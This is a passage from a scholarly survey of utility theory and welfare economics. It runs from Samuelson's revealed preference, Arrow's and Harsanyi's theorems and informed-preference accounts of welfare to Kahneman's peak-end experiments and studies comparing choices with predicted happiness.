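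Many accounts present the young Samuelson as the leading behaviourist. In the standard story, as Hands tells it, revealed preference was an attempt to rebuild the theory of demand on behaviour alone. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson’s Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson's contributions are consistent with one another, and they do seem to have different aims. In 1938 Samuelson wanted to do without what remained of utility, but by 1948 he was presenting purchases as a way to discover a person's preferences, provided those preferences form a consistent pattern. When Houthakker published his theorem in 1950, Samuelson said that he had always been looking for a theory with the same observable implications as ordinal utility.

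Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, examined Samuelson's work on utility from 1936 to the doctoral dissertation he submitted in November 1940. He found that Samuelson tried conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937, then advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938. Moscati therefore thinks it misleading to call Samuelson a committed behaviourist. The complaint about "vestigial traces" appeared in February 1938, just before Samuelson's position settled, so it is poor evidence of what he thought for the rest of his career. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, traces the beginnings of Samuelson's ordinalism to a 1937 article in which he set out to measure utility but doubted the assumptions this required. Economists who define preference as choice can't easily cite Samuelson as their authority.

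### What the chooser believed

Suppose a thirsty person finds two glasses of water on a table, one of them poisoned, and drinks the poisoned one. They probably wanted plain water and believed that the glass contained it. But if choice defines preference, they preferred the poison, and we should expect them to choose it again even if both glasses were labelled. Somebody else might drink from the same glass because they know about the poison and want to die. Both people make the same choice, so an observer can tell their preferences apart only by finding out what each of them believed.

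In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He agrees that they were right to want testable theories, but denies that such theories must avoid all reference to states of mind. He uses game theory to make the point, because what people do in a game depends on what they expect others to do. For example, someone who prefers a quiet café may go to a noisy one because they expect a friend to be there. If the friend is waiting at the quiet café, they end up in the noisy one without their friend, which is the outcome they wanted least.

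In *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use a gambling example to show that what an observer should infer from a choice can depend on what the chooser believes. After a coin has come up heads six times in a row, a person asks to receive huckleberries if the next flip is heads and blueberries if it is tails. After six tails, they ask for the reverse. If they believe that a run makes the opposite result more likely, they are asking for blueberries on the result they expect, so they like blueberries more. If they believed instead that runs tend to continue, the same choices would show that they like huckleberries more.

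Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that people with different motives can make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent, they might each care about the other's sentence, or they might care only about their own and follow a moral rule against betraying a partner. Their behaviour is the same in either case, so it does not reveal how they rank the outcomes.

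The theory of demand assumes that buyers know what they are buying. Defenders of revealed preference can fairly call this reasonable for ordinary shopping, since somebody who has bought the same bread every week for years probably does know. The assumption is much less safe for medicines, pensions or used cars. Even where it is safe, it concerns what buyers believe, so choice alone is not enough to reveal a preference.

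Behaviourists can also include beliefs in the definition of preference, so that preferring water to poison means choosing water *when one knows which is which*. Francesco Guala objects that this brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to remove. Behaviourists cannot avoid the problem by inferring beliefs from behaviour too, because they would first need to know the person's preferences. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may expect a dry day or may not mind getting wet. Thoma accepts that economists should describe options as the chooser understands them, but still treats preferences as patterns in choice. That may save the definition, but it means that observers need evidence about beliefs as well as choices. Computer scientists met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behaviour.

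### Consistent choices and good ones

Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* describes the aim of revealed preference as telling from a consumer's choices whether they were "better off" after a change in prices. Suppose a person buys x when they could have afforded y, and a later change in prices leaves them with y. If their tastes have stayed the same and they knew what they were buying, the weak axiom supports the conclusion that they are now lower on their own scale of preferences. To call them worse off, an economist also has to accept, as Hicks did, that being lower on that scale is the same as being worse off.

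None of the axioms supports the further step of treating a person's choices as a measure of their welfare. The axioms restrict only how the quantities a person buys at different prices may fit together, and choices can satisfy them whether or not they do the chooser any good. If a carer does all the shopping for an elderly parent, the purchases may satisfy the strong axiom, but a utility function fitted to the receipts would describe the parent's tastes and be a poor measure of how well the carer is doing.

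In 1977, in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complained that economists expect one ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually choose. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked. It could if the four coincided, and experiments that compare people's choices with their well-being can partly test whether they do. Consistent choices are not evidence that they coincide. Someone who wrongly believes that a tonic protects their heart may buy it for thirty years, buying more when it is cheap and less when it is expensive, without ever violating the strong axiom, and their purchases would be the same if the tonic worked.

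## Could utility still be measured, and people compared, after the ordinalists?

Pareto's proof and the axioms of revealed preference deal with people who know exactly what they will get. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between gambles, and found that such choices can reveal more than how a person ranks the prizes.

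### Utility from gambles

Suppose a person ranks prize A above B, and B above C. An experimenter offers them either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C. They take the gamble if A is nearly certain and refuse it if C is nearly certain, so at some probability in between they are indifferent. Say this happens at a 70 per cent chance of A. The experimenter sets u(A) at 1 and u(C) at 0, and takes B's utility to be the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

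u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If the same person is indifferent between another prize, D, and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C, then u(D) is 0.4. The experimenter can now predict a choice the person has not yet made. A coin toss between B and D has an average, or *expected*, utility of 0.55, and one between A and C has 0.5, so the person should prefer the toss between B and D.

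The prediction depends on a few axioms. The person must rank all gambles consistently, and there must always be some probability that makes them indifferent, as there was for B. They must also satisfy the *independence axiom*, which implies that they can replace a prize in a gamble with something they find equally good and be no better or worse off. So they can replace B with a 70 per cent chance of A, and D with a 40 per cent chance, which turns the coin toss into a 55 per cent chance of A. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in their 1947 second edition that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks gambles by expected utility. Many people violate the independence axiom in experiments that Maurice Allais devised, and no utility function of this kind fits their choices.

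The experimenter chose the numbers for A and C freely. With 100 and 20 instead of 1 and 0, B would get 76, which is still seven-tenths of the way from C to A. But squaring the original numbers, which Pareto's proof allows, would give B 0.49 and wrongly imply that the person is indifferent between B and a 49 per cent chance of A with C otherwise. The new utility is therefore cardinal in the modern sense, like the Celsius scale.

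The method also requires people to believe the stated probabilities. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a solution in 1926, which was to find an event that a person is equally willing to bet on or against, and treat its probability for that person as one-half. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe how Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried this in the 1950s. Their subjects seemed to prefer one side of a fair coin to the other, and odd numbers on a die to even ones, so the experimenters used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. They derived utilities for winning or losing a few cents, but the data did not settle whether the theory was correct.

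### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

Economists disagreed about what the new numbers measured. Suppose a person prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between y and x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

Many economists took this to mean that the person prefers w to x by *more* than they prefer y to z. If so, economists could use gambles to measure the strengths of preference that Jevons and Pigou had needed. Others thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had found a different kind of cardinal utility, or that theirs was really ordinal. In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg compared the older notion with the new one in his article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*.

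Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the main argument against the first reading in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin accept it. The axioms concern only which gambles a person prefers, and rearranging an inequality cannot add information about how strongly the person prefers anything.

If Edgeworth's hedonimeter existed, it might record that someone gets 100 units of pleasure from A, 49 from B and none from C. If that person cared only about average pleasure, they would be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of A and otherwise C. A more cautious person with the same readings might demand a 70 per cent chance of A before giving up B. So would a person who cared only about the average but got 70 units from B, with the same readings for A and C. If utility is set at 1 for A and 0 for C, the cautious person and this last person both have u(B) = 0.7. B gives them different amounts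 of pleasure, but an observer could not tell which person was which from their choices between these gambles.

Even the gaps between the numbers depend on a decision to combine them by averaging. An economist could instead raise 10 to the power of each number, so that the values of A, B and C change from 1, 0.7 and 0 to 10, about 5 and 1. To value a gamble, the economist would raise each prize's new number to the power of its probability and multiply the results. This rule predicts the same choices, but B is now less than halfway from C to A, rather than 70% of the way. Baccelli and Mongin call von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility "relatively cardinal" because its gaps are fixed only once an economist adopts the averaging formula.

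Pareto had considered a more direct way to measure strength of preference. He wrote in the *Manual* that people can tell whether one change would please them more than another, but he thought such judgments too imprecise for science. Lange took up the idea in 1934, and in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt proved that consistent judgments of this kind can give a cardinal utility. Allen objected in 1935 that nobody could express these judgments through choices, so economists would have to rely on introspection or ask people.

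Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed a way around this in 1955, which Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend as the most promising of the three methods Suppes considered. Suppose someone owns a toaster and a waxer, and may swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If they swap the toaster, they seem to care more about the first improvement. But they are also simply choosing a waffle iron and a waxer over a toaster and a blender. The choice measures the two improvements separately only if the value of each appliance does not depend on what else the person owns. Fisher's measure based on bread and oil needed the same assumption, and choices alone could not confirm it in either case.

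### One person's scale and another's

Even a perfect measure of one person's strength of preference would not show how to compare two people. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines five kindergarten children and two options, x and y. Four children prefer x, which gives each of them a choice of 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has an illness that will kill her under x but that doctors will treat under y.

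Suppose an economist gives each child's better option a utility of 1 and the worse option 0. The total is then 4 for x and 1 for y, so x wins. Each child's numbers correctly represent that child's preferences, including preferences between gambles on x and y. The economist's mistake is to treat the gap between 0 and 1 as the same size for every child, which assumes that one more toy to choose from matters as much to one child as survival does to another. An economist who rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 has therefore compared people, perhaps without meaning to.

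We can also compare people without measuring anyone's utility on a cardinal scale. We can judge, for example, that the dying child is worse off than the others without saying how much worse off she is. Sen treated measurement and comparison as separate questions in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), and the table below follows his approach.

| Each person's utility is | If utilities are not comparable between people | If utilities are comparable between people |
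|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Identify Pareto improvements; count votes | Also identify who is worst off, and so apply Rawls's rule |
| Cardinal | Also compare the sizes of one person's own gains | Also compare one person's gain with another's loss, and so add up utilities |

Utilitarians need to compare only gains and losses, so people's scales must have the same unit but may start from different zeros. Adding 10 to all of one person's numbers raises the total for every policy by 10 and leaves the policies in the same order. Rawls's rule requires comparable levels, because adding 10 to one person's numbers could change who counts as worst off. An economist who wants to use both rules, or to measure inequality of utility, has to compare both gains and levels.

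### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered what economists could do with rankings alone. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* begins with three voters who must choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks cold war first, hot war second and disarmament last, and the third ranks hot war first, disarmament second and cold war last. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet had noticed this problem with majority voting in 1785. Arrow saw that Scitovsky's reversal of the compensation test was a similar failure, and he asked whether every method of combining people's rankings has such problems.

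He proved that it does if there are at least three options and the method has to satisfy some apparently mild conditions. *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) made the theorem famous. In the simpler form that Arrow later gave it, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule turns any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, society does too.
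- There is no dictator, whose preference for one option over another always becomes society's.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

The last condition, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, rules out a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. If three people rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x, x gets 6 points and y gets 7. If the last two people move z to the bottom, x rises to 8 points and overtakes y, although nobody has changed how they rank x against y.

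Borda's method may still pick up some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Someone who ranks z between y and x may prefer y to x more strongly than someone who ranks y just above x. Sen thought this was weak evidence, because many options can fit into a small gap in satisfaction while a large gap contains none. Pearce argues that a sympathetic observer who knows only people's rankings should use whatever clues those rankings contain, and should therefore reject Arrow's condition.

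But Arrow had ruled out comparisons before he imposed any of the four conditions. He assumed that "utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", so his rules may use only each person's ranking of the options. Such a rule must treat Pearce's five children like any other group that splits four to one. The independence condition has no effect here because there are only two options, but the rule still cannot use the fact that one child would die. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, observes that economists who gave up comparisons were left with much the same information that Borda and Condorcet had used to study voting. Bentham's followers had also compared one person's gain with another's loss.

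Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utility would not help if economists still refused to compare people. If society's ranking of x and y may depend only on people's utilities from x and y, the rule has just two numbers for each person. The zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, so changing them can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Without a third option or another person's scale to measure the gap against, the two numbers show only which option the person prefers.

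Comparing utility between people provides a way around Arrow's theorem. A rule that can compare people's levels of utility can rank options by how well off the worst-off person is, and break ties by looking at the next worst off. This gives a complete ranking with no dictator, respects unanimous preferences and uses only people's utilities from the two options being ranked. Adding up utilities also works if gains and losses are comparable between people. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* suggests that Arrow's theorem may point to the difficulty of judging social welfare from individual rankings alone. That reading is better than the popular one, that Arrow proved no reasonable judgment about social welfare is possible.

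Arrow also saw that deciding which preferences to count requires a value judgment. A person may dislike smoke from a nearby factory and also dislike the existence of "heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would say only the first dislike should affect policy, but the formal theory does not distinguish between them.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to defend adding up people's utilities. Earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick had taken this for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi derived a social welfare function from assumptions about how individuals and society rank gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark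 debate on utilitarianism*, sets out a version with these premises:

1. The ranking of gambles as better or worse for each person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The ranking of gambles as better or worse for society satisfies them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for somebody, it is better for society.

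It follows that society's ranking has the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where each U is one person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and each weight a can be positive.

By the third premise, two gambles that give everybody the same expected utilities are equally good for society, so W depends only on the list of those utilities. A coin toss between two gambles gives each person the average of their two expected utilities. By the second premise, it also gives society the average of the two values of W. The same holds for any other probabilities, so averaging two lists must always average their values of W. Only a weighted sum has this property, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

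Multiplying utilities lacks this property. Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. The product is zero in both cases, but a coin toss between the outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 2, and the product of those is 4. Rawls's rule fails in the same way, because the worse-off person has a utility of 0 in either outcome, but both people have an expected utility of 2 under the coin toss.

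Someone who cares about equality can reject the third premise. Suppose a second coin toss gives both people 4 or both 0. Each person has an expected utility of 2 in this toss and in the earlier one, so the premise implies that the two gambles are equally good for society. But only the earlier one leaves one person far better off than the other. Greaves also reports a different objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, that a gamble may look good to everybody because they are mistaken about the facts, and respecting people's tastes does not require society to share their mistakes.

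The premises do not determine the weights, because each weight depends on the units of that person's utility, as in the Bergson-Samuelson function. An economist can choose everyone's units so that all the weights equal 1, but that would not show that the people count equally. Robbins's visitor, who believed that members of his caste feel ten times as much satisfaction as others, could accept every premise and still give his own caste ten times the weight. The theorem shows that anyone who ranks gambles for society as the premises require is using some set of weights, but it does not show which weights are correct.

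Harsanyi thought that the weights could have an objective basis if enough were known about the people concerned, and would otherwise depend on value judgments. He argued separately for equal weights by imagining an observer who chooses between societies with an equal chance of being put in anybody's place. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that such an observer, if rational, will rank societies by "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals". The equal chances give everybody's utility the same weight in the average. But the observer must first decide whether one life with one person's tastes is better than another life with somebody else's, and by how much, which already requires comparing people.

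### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a problem that would remain even if everybody agreed on the weights. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi added up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and his theorem does not show that the two are the same quantity.

Suppose two people's welfare is comparable, and each chooses the gamble with the highest expected square root of their own welfare. One policy gives them welfare of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. Adding welfare favours the first policy, by 100 to 72. Adding the square roots favours the second, by 12 to 10. Harsanyi's formula, with equal weights, adds the square roots, so it selects the policy that a utilitarian would reject. Each person's utility rises with their welfare, so both measures rank outcomes in the same order for that person, but the relative sizes of the gaps between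 outcomes differ.

Sen wrote that his own numbers for welfare came from introspection, and that he had no obligation to use utilities from gambles instead. Harsanyi replied that using utilities from gambles to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare was a "camouflage operation". Greaves argues that the dispute is mostly about words. Before the 1940s, the idea of "how much better" one life is than another may have been too vague to refer to a single quantity. Similarly, whether one cubic box is "twice as big" as another depends on whether "big" refers to width, the area of a face or volume. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to make "welfare" more precise by measuring it with gambles.

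This is a good defence against critics who cannot say what else they mean by the size of welfare. It works less well against Jevons, who held that two equally happy days contain twice as much pleasure as one. Someone might be indifferent between one happy day for certain and an even chance of three such days or none. Their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for three days would be only twice that for one, while Jevons would have called it three times as much pleasure. He could not measure intensity, but his claim about duration was definite, and it conflicts with the measure taken from gambles.

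### What survived of ordinalism

Baccelli and Mongin divide the ordinalist position into three claims: utility numbers only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices reveal only those rankings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the first claim, since their utility also represents preferences. They showed that choices between gambles reveal more than a ranking of the *prizes*, but the extra information is about the person's attitude to risk. Pareto's limit on what riskless choices can show still holds unless an economist adds an assumption, such as that the value of a blender does not depend on owning a waffle iron. The second claim was never proved. A person may well prefer one thing to another strongly or weakly, even if their purchases do not reveal which.

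The ban on comparing different people's utility has weaker support. Robbins argued that such comparisons fall short of scientific evidence, which is a claim about what counts as evidence. Arrow excluded comparisons by assumption and then proved what economists could not do without them. Harsanyi's theorem allows comparisons but does not provide them. None of these arguments proves that one person's gain cannot be larger than another's loss, or that nobody can have good reason to think it is.

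## Does satisfying people's preferences make them better off?

Even if economists could measure how strongly people want things, and compare one person's wants with another's, they would still need a reason to think that people are better off when they get what they want. Hicks gave no reason when he equated the two. But ideas that were common among economists of his time suggest an argument for the *preference satisfaction view*, on which a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer:

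1. A standard of welfare must rest on evidence that anyone can observe.
2. It must not impose an outsider's values on the person whose welfare is in question.
3. Pleasure fails the first test, because nobody can observe another person's feelings. A list of good things such as health and knowledge fails the second, because an outsider has to draw it up.
4. Preferences pass both tests, because people reveal them by choosing and the preferences are their own.
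5. So a person's welfare is the satisfaction of their preferences.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish what welfare is, because they only concern which standard economists can use. A doctor who has only a set of scales can reasonably weigh every patient, but shouldn't conclude that health is weight. The premises might still support the weaker conclusion that economists should use preferences because they have nothing better.

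### Testing the premises

Hands notes that John Stuart Mill was a staunch empiricist who also defended introspection in economics, so it was possible to demand evidence without ruling out feelings. Economists later adopted a stricter standard, by which feelings are unobservable. Preferences are unobservable by that standard too, because anyone who infers a preference from a choice also has to infer what the chooser believed. Economists who accept that inference have no obvious reason to object to inferring pain from a gasp.

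The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision theorists Wakker and Sarin made a similar argument in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They noted that the loudness of a noise is as private as pleasure or pain, yet psychologists routinely measure it by asking people to rate noises. The ratings rise with the physical strength of the sound in much the same way for different people, and ratings of sugar solutions and electric shocks are similarly orderly. This is good evidence that one person's reports track what that person feels. It does less to answer Jevons's doubt about comparing two people, because their ratings could rise in the same way even if one of them felt everything more strongly.

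The second premise is stronger. Levy and Peart quote Pareto's example of a man who eats a whole chicken. A moralist tells him that he would enjoy it more if he gave half to his neighbour, and the man replies that he has tried this and didn't enjoy it more. Pareto thought it absurd to argue with him, because "the individual is the sole judge of what he likes or dislikes". That seems right about liking, but a person who dislikes spinach may still be wrong about whether it would protect them from a disease, and Pareto accepted factual claims of that kind.

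The preference satisfaction view can also impose an outsider's values. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette more than anything else on offer but believes that smoking it will make their life worse. An economist who holds the view must say that the smoker is better off with the cigarette, which contradicts the smoker's own opinion.

Reported life satisfaction also passes both tests. Economists can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Anyone can read the answers, and the people who give them apply their own standards. The answers may be careless or biased, but purchases may be too.

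### Getting what one wants and gaining nothing

A diner with a severe nut allergy chooses cake over fruit without knowing that the cake contains almonds. The diner ends up in hospital despite getting what they preferred. Defenders of the view that satisfying preferences makes people better off usually reply that only *informed* preferences count, meaning those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts.

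Harsanyi defended a version of this in a 1977 essay. He held that the ultimate test of what is good for people is what they themselves want, a principle he called preference autonomy. But he distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded sadism, envy and other antisocial preferences when calculating social welfare.

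Preference autonomy is a better reason to let people decide than to believe that they decide well, and the same is true of the earlier appeal to individuals as the best judges of their own needs. Harsanyi's correction for mistakes replaces actual preferences with informed ones, which are a more plausible account of welfare but lack much of what made preferences attractive. Nobody chooses with all the relevant facts, so economists can't observe a fully informed choice and have to work out what the person would have wanted. This is easy in the case of the diner and the almonds but very hard for a student choosing a career. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant and what counts as careful reasoning, which leaves more room for an outsider's values.

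In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that more information does not resolve. On a train, you meet a stranger with a disease that seems likely to be fatal. You feel sympathy and strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again, and years later the stranger recovers, but you never hear about it. Your preference was satisfied and wasn't based on a mistake, yet it is hard to believe that the recovery made *your* life better.

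Defenders can reply that only preferences about a person's own life count, but they then have to say which preferences those are. A parent may want their children to flourish after the parent's death, and people disagree about whether that is part of the parent's own good. Choices don't show whether a preference is about the person's own life. If someone would pay £20 to protect a canyon they will never visit, a cost-benefit analysis may record a £20 benefit to that person, although they were thinking only of the canyon.

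In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) argues that a preference compares options in terms of everything that matters to the person. Such a preference can reflect duty, love or spite as well as self-interest. If being better off simply meant getting what one prefers, nobody who chose freely and knew the facts could ever sacrifice their own interests. A person who gave a kidney to a stranger out of duty would, by definition, have done what was best for themselves.

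### Preferences as evidence

Some philosophers still think these problems can be solved. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers recent objections while keeping the claim that satisfying informed preferences *constitutes* welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, rejected that claim because false beliefs sometimes lead people to prefer what is worse for them, and because preferences are not always self-interested. But they argued that welfare economics can do without it, since economists need only treat preferences as *evidence* of welfare. Preferences are evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

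Someone who buys a warm coat before winter probably meets both conditions. The person who pays to protect the canyon doesn't meet the first, and a person choosing between complicated pensions may not meet the second. Economists can use this approach without agreeing on what welfare is. An economist who thinks welfare is happiness and another who thinks it is health and friendship can both take buying the coat as a sign that the buyer will benefit.

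Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replied that this does not solve the problem, because someone still has to show that preferences are a reliable enough guide to welfare, which requires other evidence about welfare. People trust a barometer because they have also seen the weather for themselves. Economists who consider only choices cannot tell when those choices are a poor guide to welfare.

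### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman and colleagues proposed going back to Bentham for that other evidence. They used *decision utility* for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and *experienced utility* for how pleasant or unpleasant it is to live through. Pigou had separated desire from satisfaction in a similar way. Their first example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient gasps at each shock but forgets it by the next morning, and so has no preference between the toasters. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility despite their different experienced utilities.

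Experienced utility itself comes in several forms. *Instant utility* is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. *Remembered utility* is their later judgment of a whole episode, and *predicted utility* is what they expect an episode to be like. *Total utility* is what the episode was actually worth, which Kahneman and colleagues calculated from the record of its moments. They assumed that:

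- adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged;
- making any moment better never makes the total lower;
- replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They proved that total utility must then rank episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero at the neutral point. This is close to the area that Jevons and Edgeworth took under a curve of feeling. But the theorem requires only that a person can say which of two moments is better and which moments are neutral. The function v converts those rankings into amounts, and the axioms don't determine its shape.

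Some comparisons don't depend on the shape of v. Adding half a minute of pain to an episode, with nothing else changed, cannot raise the integral. Kahneman and several colleagues had used this fact in an experiment published in 1993. Thirty-two people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose slowly to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the long trial first. The experimenters then told the participants that they would repeat one of the trials and let them choose which.

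Twenty-two of the 32 people, or 69 per cent, chose the longer trial. Of the 21 whose pain ratings fell clearly in the last half-minute, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. When the experiment was repeated with 37 new people, 65 per cent chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explained this by the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst (or best) moment and its end. Among the 21, pain averaged 8.5 on a 14-point scale after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. Suppose, for simplicity, that pain stayed at 8.5 for the whole first minute and then fell steadily. If pain ratings can be added up over time, the long trial contained about 38 per cent more pain than the short one. But its peak-end average was 6.45, against 8.5 for the short trial, so people remembered it as less bad.

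When experimenters described a long and a short trial side by side, almost everybody picked the short one, so the participants don't seem to have wanted more pain. They relied on memories that didn't include how long the pain had lasted.

### The colonoscopy studies

In a more realistic test, published in 1996, Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier had colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital rate their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rate the total pain of the procedure. The peak-end average had a correlation of 0.67 with the later ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The length of the procedure had a correlation of only 0.03, although it varied a great deal around an average of 23 minutes. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead, and the peak-end average of those estimates predicted the patients' own later ratings about as well (0.71). The observer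 seems to have judged fairly accurately which patients were suffering more, though Robbins doubted that science could compare one mind with another.

The 1996 study was observational, but Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This prolonged the discomfort but made the last moments milder than the ones before. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

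| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in memory are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence about later behaviour is weaker. Over a median of 5.3 years, chance could easily have produced the difference in return rates. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings. After the adjustment, the estimated odds of returning were 41 per cent higher in the group given the longer procedure, with a margin of error from 2 to 96 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, because more patients in the standard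 group had already had a colonoscopy, and such patients return more often anyway. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes the return rates as significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment.

Later research supports duration neglect more clearly than the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgments, but the average of all the moments predicted those judgments about equally well. In the 2003 trial, too, average pain was more closely related to remembered discomfort (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). People therefore seem to remember fairly well how bad an experience was on average, but they neglect its duration, which had essentially no effect in the combined results.

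This is a serious problem for anyone who treats choices as a measure of experience, because people who choose from memory will give too little weight to how long things last. It doesn't settle which procedure is better for a patient, since a patient who remembers less discomfort may return for the next examination, which may find a cancer early. Armitage argues that doctors who prolong the discomfort without telling patients still fail to respect their autonomy, and notes that nobody knows whether the effect would persist if the patients were told.

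Kahneman and colleagues claimed only that experienced utility is a good measure where a separate value judgment makes it the relevant one, not that pleasure and pain are all that matters. Their experiments involved short episodes in which people were passive, but many things people care about are harder to divide into episodes. Total utility requires outcomes whose value is independent of what comes before and after them, and *Back to Kahneman* questions how often anyone can find one. A wedding, for example, affects how a couple feel about many later days.

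### Would people choose what they think would make them happier?

The volunteers with their hands in cold water chose badly because their memory of the experience was inaccurate. People might also knowingly choose something they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) looked for such choices. They gave 2,699 people pairs of imaginary options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The participants were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults from a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University.

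In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and the other pays $140,000 but allows only six. The table shows answers from people who were asked both questions, leaving out students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Sample | Would choose the job they expect to be happier in | Happier with more sleep, but would choose more money | Happier with more money, but would choose more sleep |
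|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National survey | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Over all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. That is a strong relationship, though with two options, random answers would agree half the time. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time, friends or a shorter commute, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Among students choosing between a career that interested them and a more practical one, 35 per cent expected the interesting career to make them happier but would choose the practical one, while only 3 per cent gave the opposite answers. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, the two answers disagreed just 5 per cent of the time, and in no consistent direction.

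Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices within scenarios, while the other eleven together accounted for 21 per cent. All twelve together accounted for 41 per cent. After happiness, the most important were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

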